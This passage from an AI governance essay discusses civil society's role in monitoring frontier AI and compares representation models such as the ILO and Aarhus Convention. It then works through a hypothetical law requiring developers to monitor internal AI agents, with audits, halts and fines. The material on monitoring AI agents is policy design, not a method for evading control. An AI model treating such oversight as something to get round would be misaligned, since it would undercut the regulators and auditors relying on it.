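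Civil society has contributed most to frontier AI so far through independent monitoring, because METR, Apollo Research and Transluce do work that no government agency was doing in the same depth. Monitoring is also the contribution that depends most on the companies' cooperation. AI evaluators can't see a training run unless the developer gives them access, whereas landmine researchers can interview villagers without asking the army.

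### Speaking and voting

Civil society has had less success in gaining representation. At the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, civil society groups could contribute, but two diplomats wrote the summary. CADE, an alliance of civil society organisations, described the summary as "finally published" in its headline. Executives had better access a few weeks earlier, when, as Brookings notes, the G7 brought the heads of frontier AI companies to the leaders' table at Évian in France.

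Some international bodies give outsiders much more than a chance to speak:

| Body | What groups outside government can do |
|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI | Contribute to discussions |
| Talks on the Council of Europe's AI treaty | Comment in full sessions, but not join the group that drafted the text |
| Landmine treaty talks in Oslo, 1997 | Attend and speak, but not vote |
| Aarhus Convention on environmental rights | File complaints against governments with a compliance committee |
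| Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria | Fill 3 of the 20 voting seats on the board |
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | Cast half the votes, shared equally by workers and employers |

Governments have to offer more to groups whose votes they need. Each of the ILO's 187 member countries sends four delegates, two from government, one representing workers and one representing employers, which makes 748 votes if everyone attends. A new convention needs two-thirds, or 499. Governments hold only 374, so even if they all agree, they need another 125 votes from workers or employers. At the UN Dialogue, by contrast, governments could hear from every group without changing their positions.

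It is harder to decide who should vote on AI than on labour standards. A trade union's members can replace its leaders, while an AI safety charity may have a handful of donors and no members. Companies would also want votes, and if they held a quarter of them, as employers do in the ILO, they could ally with reluctant governments. The Aarhus model avoids most of these problems by letting groups file complaints and entitling them to an answer. They can then expose a broken rule without anyone having to decide whom they represent.

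### One rule, from drafting to sanction

As an example of how the tasks could be divided, suppose a law requires developers to monitor every internal AI agent that can reach the internet or alter a model in training, and to stop the work if the monitoring fails.

| Stage | Government | Companies | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Writes the rule and sets the size of developer it covers | Explain how their agents work and what monitoring costs | Comments on the published draft |
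| Adoption | Votes | No vote | No vote |
| Daily compliance | Receives reports and protects whistleblowers | Run the monitoring and report failures within 24 hours | Gives whistleblowers legal help |
| Audit | Chooses the auditors and pays them from a levy on developers | Give auditors the access their own safety staff have | Supplies some of the auditors |
| Publication | Keeps the full report and rules on redactions | Request redactions and give reasons | Reads the public version and challenges redactions |
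| Sanction | Orders a halt, imposes fines and answers complaints | Can appeal to a court | Can file a complaint if the regulator does nothing |

Companies help draft regulation because officials would otherwise write rules that miss dangerous systems or stop harmless ones. They do not choose their auditors, because an auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The organisations that audit a developer should be separate from those that campaign about it.

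Suppose a developer's monitoring of its AI agents fails on a Monday, but the developer lets the agents keep working. The auditors notice the gap in the logs on Thursday and tell the regulator the same day. The developer has two days to explain. If the explanation is inadequate, the regulator orders the work to stop and sends the developer's board the full report. If the regulator does nothing for 30 days, any registered group may file a complaint, which the regulator has to answer in public. A court can review the halt, but the work stays stopped during the review unless the judge orders otherwise.

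The fine has to reflect the chance of getting caught. If a developer saves $50 million by skipping the monitoring and auditors catch two cases in five, any fine below $125 million leaves it better off cheating on average. The halt may deter it more, since a developer can't recover two months lost in a close race. The developer could restart the work only after the auditors had tested the repaired monitoring and the regulator had accepted their report.
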